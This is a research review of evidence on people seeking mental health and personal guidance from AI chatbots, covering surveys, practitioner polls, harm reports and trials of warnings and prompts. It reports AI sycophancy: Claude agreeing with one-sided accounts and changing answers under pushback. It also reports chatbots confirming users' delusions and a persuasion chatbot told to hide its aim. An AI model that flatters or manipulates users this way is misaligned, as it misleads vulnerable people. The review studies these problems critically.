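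The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. The records can't show why. Newer models may have contributed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal matters. Fewer people may also have sent feedback about simple errors as the models improved, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of those rated.

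### Personal guidance and how often it flatters

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, leaving about 639,000. In about 6% of these, users asked for personal guidance, meaning that they wanted to know what they in particular should do. Of these requests, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance.

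An AI grader then judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, based on whether it was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. The grader found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships therefore made up about a third of the sycophantic ones, although they were only an eighth of the total. Typical examples were agreeing that a partner was in the wrong after hearing one side, and reading romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because the user hoped for it.

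A user who judges Claude by its advice on health or careers could easily expect too much of its advice on a quarrel.

The figures also cast doubt on arguing with a chatbot as a way to check its advice. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations and in 15% of the others on average. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and in 9% of those without. Some of this difference comes from the grading, because Claude could fail the test of holding its position only if a user challenged it. But that failure is the one that matters to a user testing the advice. If they object and the chatbot changes its answer, they can't tell whether it did so because of the objection's merits or simply because they objected.

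Anthropic used these findings in training. Its researchers identified ways users push back and wrote artificial relationship problems based on them. Claude produced two replies to each problem, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's written principles. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and it also improved on other kinds of guidance.

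The halved rate comes from a stress test, not ordinary use. The researchers took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, gave the new model the first part as though it had written those replies itself, and graded what it wrote next. This is hard because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has apparently said. The result doesn't show that the rate in real relationship conversations fell from 25% to about 12%. If some of the test conversations were Opus 4.6's own failures, that model would also look worse than it usually is, because those conversations were chosen for its failures. Anthropic adds that it can't credit the new training data with the improvement, because so much changes between models.

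Another weakness is that Anthropic used Claude to study Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, and people checked only a small subset of the results. A copy of Claude had also graded the training examples, so the new model may have partly learned to produce what Claude rates highly, which a different grader might rate lower. However, Anthropic published unflattering figures, and outsiders can't get access to records on this scale. Sharma and colleagues have released their grading instructions, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own chatbots. Until some do, the rates apply only to Claude and its users.

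### How many people ask chatbots for this kind of help

Company records count conversations, so they are a poor guide to the share of people who seek such help. Surveys can estimate that share, but their results vary widely. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* lists survey results from 5% to 49%, and cites a review that found estimates from 3% to 70% of AI users, with an overall estimate of about 27%.

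Four recent surveys cover different groups. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) describes a University of Oxford study of English pupils and college students. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) used a nationally representative American panel. *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (University of Bath, 2026) covers the university's own students. Dorit Hadar Shoval surveyed Israelis who already used AI, and *בסקר ישראלי, 47% ממשתמשי הבינה המלאכותית שדיווחו על מצוקה קשה פנו אליה* (בליזובסקי, 2026) gives the main figures.

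| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolan | 24,132 students in England, mostly aged 11 to 18, early 2025 | Mental health support in the past year | 2.7% |
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, November 2025 | Ever asking for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| University of Bath | 2,020 students at one university | Mental health support in the past six months | About 25% |
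| בליזובסקי | 584 AI users in Israel | Emotional support or help with coping, at least once | 29.3% |

The difference between English and American teenagers in how likely they are to tell a chatbot about a bad day is probably smaller than the sevenfold gap between the surveys. The English students were younger, averaging 14, and answered more than six months earlier. Their question listed chatbots with clinics and other services, and a 14-year-old who asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam might not think of that as mental health support. The American question, by contrast, mentioned ordinary feelings. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about definitions in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, with a more extreme pair of figures. One AI developer found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages,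 while a charity reported that 72% of teenagers had used chatbots as "companions".

The results also depend on who answers. Only 9.1% of the students the University of Bath invited took part. If students who used AI for support were twice as likely to respond as the others, their true share would be about 14% instead of 25%. The Israeli figure leaves out everyone who doesn't use AI, so it would be lower for the whole population.

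The upward trend is easier to believe than any single estimate. McBain's team found 13.1% in 2024 and 19.2% a year later, though the survey wording changed slightly.

The surveys also consistently show that people who are struggling are more likely to ask AI for support. In Israel, 47% of AI users who reported severe distress had done so, as had more than a third of the Bath students with very low wellbeing. These figures don't show that chatbots cause distress. But because distressed people are more likely to use them for support, regression to the mean will tend to make chatbots seem more helpful than they are.

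### What users say about helpfulness, trust and other help

Most users say the advice helped. In the American survey, 91.7% of those who had asked a chatbot for advice called it helpful, compared with 55.9% of those who gave a rating in the English survey. The difference may be largely because the surveys offered different answers. The Americans could choose "very helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and two thirds chose "somewhat". The English students could also choose "neither", and nearly a third did. The percentages who were dissatisfied are much closer, at 8.3% and 12.8%. The 91.7% figure gives a generous picture, since only a quarter of the American users found the advice very helpful. It also comes from only about 184 users.

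McBain and colleagues warn that users may find advice helpful because it flatters them. The answers are also self-reports, so they don't establish whether users actually got better. Users who feel helped may still not have had enough help. Of the English students who had used a chatbot, 63.2% wanted more support than they had received.

These surveys provide less information about trust and reliance. The six questions in the American survey covered whether people had used a chatbot, whether they had asked it for advice, how often, whether it helped, whom they told and whether they had seen a clinician. None covered whether people believed the advice, acted on it or checked it. Someone who asked twenty questions out of curiosity and ignored every answer would therefore look the same in the results as someone who followed every answer.

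A survey commissioned by the UK mental health charity Mind gives some indirect evidence about why people choose a chatbot. Among people who had used one instead of formal support, such as a GP or a counsellor, about 31% said they preferred it, 18% said they could not get formal support and 11% said the existing options didn't meet their needs. Preferring a chatbot may reflect trust in its advice, but it may also reflect embarrassment, cost or the time of night. People who can't get other support may rely on a chatbot they don't trust very much. Anthropic's researchers also found users in their records who told Claude they had come to it because they couldn't reach or afford a professional.

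*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers interview studies of people with mental health problems. These studies describe favourable attitudes to chatbots alongside worries about privacy, made-up information, bad advice and a lack of real empathy. Many users therefore know in general terms that a chatbot can be wrong, but the laboratory experiments give reason to doubt that they remember this when a particular reply sounds right.

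Most users seem to have other people to turn to. Among the English students who had used a chatbot for support, 92.1% had also received support elsewhere in the past year, and 46.1% had used health or social care services. In the American survey, young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to have asked a chatbot. These findings are evidence against the idea that chatbots usually replace human help, but some users may still see people less often than they otherwise would.

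People who have other help may not use it to check the chatbot's advice. In the American survey, 63.3% of users had told nobody that they asked a chatbot about their mental health. Only 16.4% had told a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or physician, and 28.0% had told a friend. A friend who knows both sides of a quarrel could spot an error that neither the chatbot nor the user can detect, but only if the user mentions the advice. In Anthropic's guidance study, 22% of people mentioned seeking help from other people or other sources. The true share is probably higher, because nobody asked them and they had little reason to bring it up.

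### What practitioners report

Therapists can notice some changes that their clients don't report in surveys, such as a belief hardening over several weeks. Newton (2026), in *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%*, describes a British Psychological Society poll of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists. Of these, 80% were concerned that clients were becoming too reliant on AI, 87% worried about inaccurate information, and 76% said AI was harming clients' wellbeing.

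American psychologists have similar worries. The American Psychological Association surveyed 1,242 of them in April 2026, and 77% reported that their patients were using AI, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. Health Populi's *Most psychologists say their patients use AI for mental health support* (2026) adds that 97% believed chatbots could unintentionally reinforce negative behaviour or mistaken beliefs. The 97% figure doesn't show how common psychologists think this is, since someone who thinks it happens to one patient in a thousand would also agree that it could happen.

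These percentages are easy to misread because they count practitioners and not clients. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy asked therapists who work with under-18s about AI, and BACP's *Therapists warn of dangers as children turn to AI* reports that 19% had known children to receive harmful mental health advice from it. Suppose that each therapist sees 20 children and that 1% of children receive such advice. The chance that a therapist has at least one affected client is then

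1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The result would be about the same if harmful advice had reached only one young client in a hundred, or if it had reached more but most hadn't told their therapist, which is plausible given how few young users tell an adult.

Therapists also see an unrepresentative group of chatbot users. People whose problem went away after they talked to a chatbot have no reason to book an appointment, while those it didn't help may well book one. A therapist could therefore be right about every client and still have too negative a view of chatbots in general. Competing with chatbots for clients may make therapists' views more negative still, though most don't seem worried by the competition. The American Psychological Association reports that only 24% of psychologists expect patients to prefer therapy chatbots to human professionals one day.

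The practitioners' reports are most useful where users' own ratings fail. Someone who has taken a false belief from a chatbot will rate the conversation highly and may be the last to notice the problem. A therapist who knew them before might notice it. But therapists are far from perfect judges, and a client may be getting worse for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

### What reports of harm can establish

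Research on harm has grown quickly, but most of it can't show how often chatbots harm people. Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on chatbots that run on large language models:

| Subject | Papers | Main kinds of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harms in general | 32 | Argument and commentary, no new data |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | 18 tested chatbots on invented prompts or standard test questions |
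| Leaving thinking tasks to a chatbot | 15 | Correlations and interviews, with three experiments |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | 19 compared users at a single point in time |
| Delusions and psychosis | 7 | Mostly theory and rare clinical cases |

The studies with invented prompts show that a chatbot can give inappropriate replies, particularly to people in crisis. They don't show how often real users receive such replies or how the replies affect them, since a user may ignore a bad suggestion. Only two of the 29 papers on mental health support examined real conversations between patients and chatbots. Diel and colleagues conclude that nobody has studied whether inappropriate replies worsen users' mental health. The one survey of users among the 29 papers suggested that harmful content was uncommon.

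Most studies of emotional dependence find that dependent users are lonelier, more anxious or more depressed. One of the few that followed people over time, a study of 3,843 adolescents, found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on a chatbot, but that dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This suggests that many people turn to chatbots to escape problems they already have.

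Individual cases have attracted far more public attention. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) collected 71 news articles about 36 people who had a psychiatric crisis after using a chatbot. Many of the articles concerned suicides, which are far removed from everyday wellbeing advice, but they have shaped what the public and regulators think about trusting chatbots. Of the 61 articles with full information, 34 relied on chat logs or screenshots and only one on police or medical records. The study calculates its percentages by article, so a death covered by ten newspapers counts ten times as much as a death covered by one.

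A case report can establish that something is possible. A log in which a chatbot repeatedly confirms a user's delusion proves that its safeguards don't always prevent this. The log can also show how the conversation developed and whether the user announced a plan to act on what they had read, which gives researchers a mechanism to test. When many reports describe the same pattern, such as very long conversations with someone who was already vulnerable, researchers have good reason to look for it in larger records. Sharma and colleagues found similar patterns in the records they studied.

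A case report can't establish how common the harm is or whether the chatbot caused it. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot every week, and that 1 person in 100,000 has a particular kind of crisis in any given week for reasons unconnected with AI. About 1,000 users would then have that crisis each week, and each would have a chat history for reporters to find. Thirty-six cases can't show whether crises are more frequent among users than among similar people who don't use chatbots. They also can't show that chatbots are safe, because reporters never hear about most crises, and the families may not know what was in the chats.

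A detailed case can still be evidence of more than coincidence. The chatbot is a much more likely cause if the person had no history of delusions, took a specific false idea from its replies, acted on that idea, and recovered after they stopped using the chatbot. Few published cases include the medical history needed to judge this.

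## Tests of warnings, explanations and better feedback

Developers could help users judge a tool's advice by warning them about its limits, explaining its suggestions, making them pause before acting, or asking better questions afterwards. Some researchers who test these measures count less trust as success, others count less reliance, and a few count better discrimination, meaning that people follow good advice more often than bad.

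Take again the participant who answered 20 two-option questions and followed 9 of the 12 right recommendations and 6 of the 8 wrong ones. A warning could have any of these effects:

| Effect of the warning | Right advice followed (of 12) | Wrong advice followed (of 8) | Correct final answers (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less trust, same behaviour | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Less reliance on all advice | 6 | 4 | 10 |
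| Better discrimination | 9 | 2 | 15 |

Lowering users' trust has no effect here unless it changes their behaviour. If they follow less of all the advice, their answers get slightly worse, because most of the advice was right. Their answers improve only if they get better at telling good advice from bad. That improvement is also the hardest result to measure for wellbeing advice, which seldom has a right answer to check against, so most studies measure trust or intentions instead.

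### Warnings about what a chatbot can't do

For *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 768 college students to imagine that their university had introduced a chatbot for questions about stress, sleep and study pressure. A quarter of them read only a description of it. The others also read a promise to protect their data, a warning that the chatbot could not replace diagnosis, therapy or crisis care, or both. They then rated their agreement with various statements from 1 to 5:

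| Average rating | Neither message | Privacy promise | Warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of relying on the chatbot too much | 3.10 | 3.03 | 2.66 | 2.42 |
| Intention to seek professional help if needed | 3.34 | 3.39 | 3.77 | 3.96 |
| Intention to use the chatbot for limited support | 3.28 | 3.66 | 3.48 | 4.00 |
| "Calibrated trust" | 3.34 | 3.55 | 3.49 | 3.98 |

The warning reduced the expected risk of overreliance by about half a point, and students became slightly more willing to use the chatbot. But these results only reflect intentions and impressions. The students didn't talk to the chatbot or receive any advice, and nobody checked what they did later. Students who had just read that they should contact a professional if they were in severe distress could also easily guess which answers the researchers hoped for.

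The "calibrated trust" score measures whether students saw the chatbot as useful but limited. It doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense, whether trust matches the quality of the advice, because students had no advice to judge. The privacy promise alone raised the score by 0.21 points, although how a university stores data is unrelated to whether its chatbot gives good advice on sleep.

Commercial chatbots usually carry a short warning, such as "AI can make mistakes". In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared that line with fuller warnings in an experiment with 500 American adults. One group of 116 saw only the short line. The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card described a risk, gave an example of a bad reply and explained what was wrong with it. Everyone then saw the same five scripted conversations, on subjects such as loneliness,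 arthritis and healthy eating.

Trust in AI for health information averaged 2.73 out of 5 after the cards and 3.13 with the short line, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Explaining why language models make such mistakes had no clear additional effect.

People who saw the cards were no more confident about deciding when to use a language model (3.85 out of 5) than people who saw only the short line (3.97). Many people commented that they should verify important information, but they rarely wrote what they would verify or how. Lower confidence could still be a good result. Among people who saw only the short line, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and were surest about when to rely on them, so some of them probably needed to become less sure. The experiment can't show whether the cards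 improved people's decisions, because nobody had to accept or reject any advice. It also can't show whether the short line has any effect, because every group saw it.

The cards had less effect on some of the uses closest to everyday wellbeing. They made people less inclined to prefer a language model to a search engine for medical questions and for help living with a condition, but the shift for coping with stress or anxiety narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Preferences did not clearly change for advice on habits such as sleep and exercise, or for emotional companionship, the only use for which people preferred the language model with or without the cards. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people value a companion for being available and not judging them, and that warnings about its errors do little to change this.

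### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Laws in New York and California require a simpler message, with chatbots regularly reminding users that they are talking to a machine and not a human, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* (2026), which reports on an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, according to *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026).

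Laestadius and Campos-Castillo doubt that reminding users a chatbot isn't human will prevent emotional dependence, because people who are attached to a chatbot already know this. Many confide in it because it isn't a person who might judge them or gossip. MSUToday (2026) reports their concern that reminders could increase dependence by encouraging users to share intimate details, which can strengthen attachment. A reminder could also hurt someone who feels that the chatbot is their only support. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo base these arguments on related research, not on a trial of the reminders, and they call for studies of when and how to deliver them.

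The nearest test concerns politics. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that tried to persuade them to support it. About a third saw no label, a third saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, 13.1 with the label alone and 6.3 with the label and instructions. The label gave people almost no new information, since 98 to 99% of each group knew they had talked to an AI.

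This suggests that a reminder alone won't make people much less likely to follow a chatbot's advice. It also fits the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which flattering replies swayed people equally whether they were labeled as coming from an AI or a human. But the laws are aimed largely at attachment, which may build up over months, and this experiment measured opinions after one short conversation.

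Disclosing the instructions roughly halved the chatbot's influence, but this does not show that people became better at judging its arguments. The chatbot argued with facts and evidence, and the experiment did not test whether people still accepted its sound arguments and rejected its weak ones. A wellbeing chatbot could similarly disclose that it tends to take the user's side, or that its maker earns more when people use it longer. There seems to be no published test of either disclosure, nor any trial of whether the reminders required in New York and California change how often people follow advice.

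*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) proposes two further notices, also untested. One would warn new users that talking to AI may gradually reduce their preference for human support. The other would appear when a conversation turns from a practical task to emotional support, when the user may be least able to take in the notice.

### Explanations and stated uncertainty

A tool can also give reasons for each suggestion. If the stated reason for a walk is that the user has been sitting all day, a user who spent the day on their feet can see the mistake. But a fluent reason may make a bad suggestion more convincing.

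*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which explanations from language models led people to rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. This matches the behavior of the physicians who accepted more AI advice, right or wrong, when it came with citations. The paper also describes a study of 457 clinicians, whose diagnoses became 9.1 percentage points less accurate when a biased AI gave them predictions with explanations. The explanations did not help them notice the bias, but the figure doesn't show that the explanations caused the drop, since the biased predictions alone could have misled the clinicians.

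Afroogh and colleagues are advocates on this question, since they want the field to stop using such explanations to win users' trust. They point out that a language model's stated reasoning often differs from the process that produced its answer. A user can therefore check the facts in an explanation, such as whether they sat all day, but can't treat it as a record of how the chatbot came to recommend the walk.

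Telling people about a system's weaknesses in advance might work better. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 UK adults to judge 15 predictions by an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Before starting, one group learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction, even though the skin in it was the same. Other groups saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, or no examples.

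Learning about this weakness did not clearly change people's overall trust in the system, once the researchers had allowed for pre-existing differences. It had some effect on their trust in individual predictions, but Ventura and colleagues call the differences inconsistent. People's trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. This is not surprising, because participants never learned which predictions were right, and the students questioned by Jones and colleagues did not calibrate without such feedback either.

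The study's measure of calibration is also limited because it compares people's trust with the AI's overall performance on the cases they saw. A person's trust could match that performance even if they couldn't tell the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones.

Statements of the AI's certainty have a better record. Zhou and colleagues cite studies in which such statements improved calibration or reduced overreliance. In a quiz, developers can check whether answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. To give a walk a 70% chance of improving someone's mood, developers of a wellbeing tool would have to know how often walks do that, and users would also need to know how often their mood would improve anyway. Few developers could honestly give both figures. The tool could at least say that a walk may help but that the user may soon feel better without one. Nobody seems to have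 tested how users respond to such a statement.

### Pauses and their cost to someone in distress

Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, and a common version asks people to commit to their own answer first. Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces overreliance, and Zhou and colleagues add that the effects of such measures vary between tasks and users. Before making a suggestion, a wellbeing tool could ask users what they would do without one. The answer would also give anyone judging the advice a rough record of the user's alternative, which they would otherwise lack.

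*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) gives some evidence that prompting people to pause can help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. In the study, 61 health workers in rural India saw four versions of a chatbot with identical health content. They liked the version that told stories about fellow workers best, but often trusted it when it was wrong. The version in the health department's official voice was their least favorite, but its bureaucratic tone led them to pause and cross-check, and they were better at judging which of its advice was correct.

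The sample was small, and these workers had official protocols to check the advice against, which someone deciding whether to message a friend does not. Still, the result is a warning to developers who choose between designs by asking users which one they prefer.

Pauses can also cause underreliance. Someone who is crying at 2 a.m. and has to write down their own plan before the app will suggest anything may close it, even if a breathing exercise would have calmed them. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the risk cards reduced confidence most among people who dislike effortful thinking, and distress probably makes such thinking harder for anyone. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to do less harm in less emotionally intense conversations, and want researchers to find out when chatbots should suspend the reminders.

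How much a pause helps depends on what the AI suggests. Delaying a breathing exercise has almost no benefit, but waiting until morning to send a message that ends a friendship could prevent lasting regret. A sensible design might therefore offer calming exercises at once and add a pause only before steps that are hard to undo. No trial with distressed users seems to have tested this design.

### Asking later, and asking about more than mood

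Tools could also ask better questions afterwards. Instead of asking only about mood an hour later, an app could return after three days and ask:

- Did you do what the app suggested, or something else?
- What happened afterwards?
- Would you make the same choice again?

Unlike a mood rating, the answers would show whether the user relied on the suggestion. They could also show whether the user later regretted a message that had seemed perfect when the chatbot wrote it.

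The UK trial's high follow-up rate suggests that people will answer questions like these, but the researchers used the answers only to measure results. No one has yet tested whether answering such questions, or seeing a summary of the answers, helps people decide which later suggestions to follow. It is also untested whether a tool would give better advice if it learned from regret instead of immediate ratings.

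A longer delay also creates problems. More unrelated things can happen in three days than in an hour, and people may forget the app's suggestion or stop using the app because the advice went badly. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) presents a statistical method for estimating the later effects of repeated prompts, but the method is designed for trials that randomize when people receive them.

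An app could also show users how often they recover without it. For example, it might show that their mood lifted on 6 of the last 10 low evenings without a suggestion and on 7 of the last 10 with one. This would correct users who assume they rarely recover by themselves, as long as the app also made clear that a one-evening difference could be chance. Similar software for therapists, which compares patients with the usual course of recovery, brings small benefits. No trial seems to have tested whether showing users their own recovery rate makes them trust wellbeing tools more appropriately.

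To calculate that rate, the app needs ratings from comparable evenings without a suggestion. It won't get them if people skip suggestions mainly when they feel only slightly low.

### Withholding suggestions at random

A micro-randomised trial solves this problem by letting chance decide, over and over, whether the same person receives a suggestion. An ordinary randomised trial assigns each person to a group once. StayWell, a 60-day text-message programme that began as a way to help Americans cope with the pandemic, used the repeated design for some of its participants. Figueroa, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing digital mental health*, analysed the results for 373 adults. The trial worked as follows:

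1. Each day, software picked one of six kinds of tip or no tip at all, each with a probability of one in seven. The tips included encouragement to exercise, to take breaks from devices and to look for something positive in a difficult situation.
2. The software also picked a time at random in the morning, early afternoon or late afternoon.
3. Three hours later, it asked the person to rate their mood from 1 to 9, whether or not they had received a tip.
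4. The next day it drew again, so over 60 days each person could expect about 51 days with a tip and 9 without.
5. The researchers compared mood ratings after each kind of tip with ratings on days without one.

Because the days were randomly assigned to the two sets, bad days, ordinary recovery and regression to the mean should affect both sets about equally. A difference between the sets that is too large to be due to chance can then be attributed to the tips.

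The trial found no such difference on average. The estimated gains in mood from the six kinds of tip ranged from 0.007 to 0.053 points, and none was statistically significant. The 95% intervals make an average gain of more than about 0.16 points unlikely for any of them.

Among all 1,121 participants, including those in two other groups, symptoms of depression fell by 25% and symptoms of anxiety by 24%. The programme would have looked very successful without comparisons between the groups, but the differences between them were not statistically significant, and one of the two other groups received no tips. The average participant started with moderate symptoms, so much of the improvement could be recovery that would have happened anyway.

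An earlier StayWell trial with 266 people gave a similar result. In *The effect of cognitive behavioral therapy text messages on mood*, Arévalo Avalos, Xu and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference in mood between days with and without a tip. Mood did rise over the first two to three weeks, and they conclude that taking part in the programme improved it. But the trial had no comparison group outside the programme, so it doesn't show whether mood would have risen anyway.

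Figueroa and colleagues found that tips about relationships or building skills seemed to help people in poor or fair health when the tips were sent in the morning. They suggest tailoring messages accordingly. Only about 93 participants were in poor or fair health, and the researchers tested many combinations of tip, time and person, so a new trial should confirm the result before app developers rely on it.

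The design shows what one more tip adds over a few hours, not what the whole programme does, because a tip on Monday may still help on Tuesday, when the person receives none. People also know when they haven't received a tip, so a placebo effect could still favour the days with one. Nine days without tips are far too few to show whether the tips help a particular person.

The choice of outcome in a trial matters as much as randomisation. In *To Prompt or Not to Prompt?*, Bidargaddi, Almirall and colleagues (2018) randomised whether a health app sent a notification, and measured whether people then used the app to record how they were doing. But app use can be a misleading measure of whether notifications help. A later trial, *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, reports that tailored notifications led people with high blood pressure to use an app more, but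 did not make them more active or reduce the salt they ate in the short term.

Withholding advice is harder when the user has asked for it. StayWell's tips were sent at times set by its software, so people weren't waiting for one. Someone who asks a chatbot what to do about a bad day will notice if it only offers sympathy. Researchers would need people's consent in advance, and shouldn't withhold help from anyone in serious distress. But they could have a chatbot listen without giving advice in a random share of ordinary conversations, then ask users about mood, actions and regret a few days later. No published trial appears to have done this.

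Developers could learn from such a trial whether the advice helps, but users could adjust their trust only if somebody showed them the result. StayWell could tell its users that its tips raised mood by less than a tenth of a point on average. Some people might then turn their attention to something more useful, while others might lose a harmless ritual they enjoyed.
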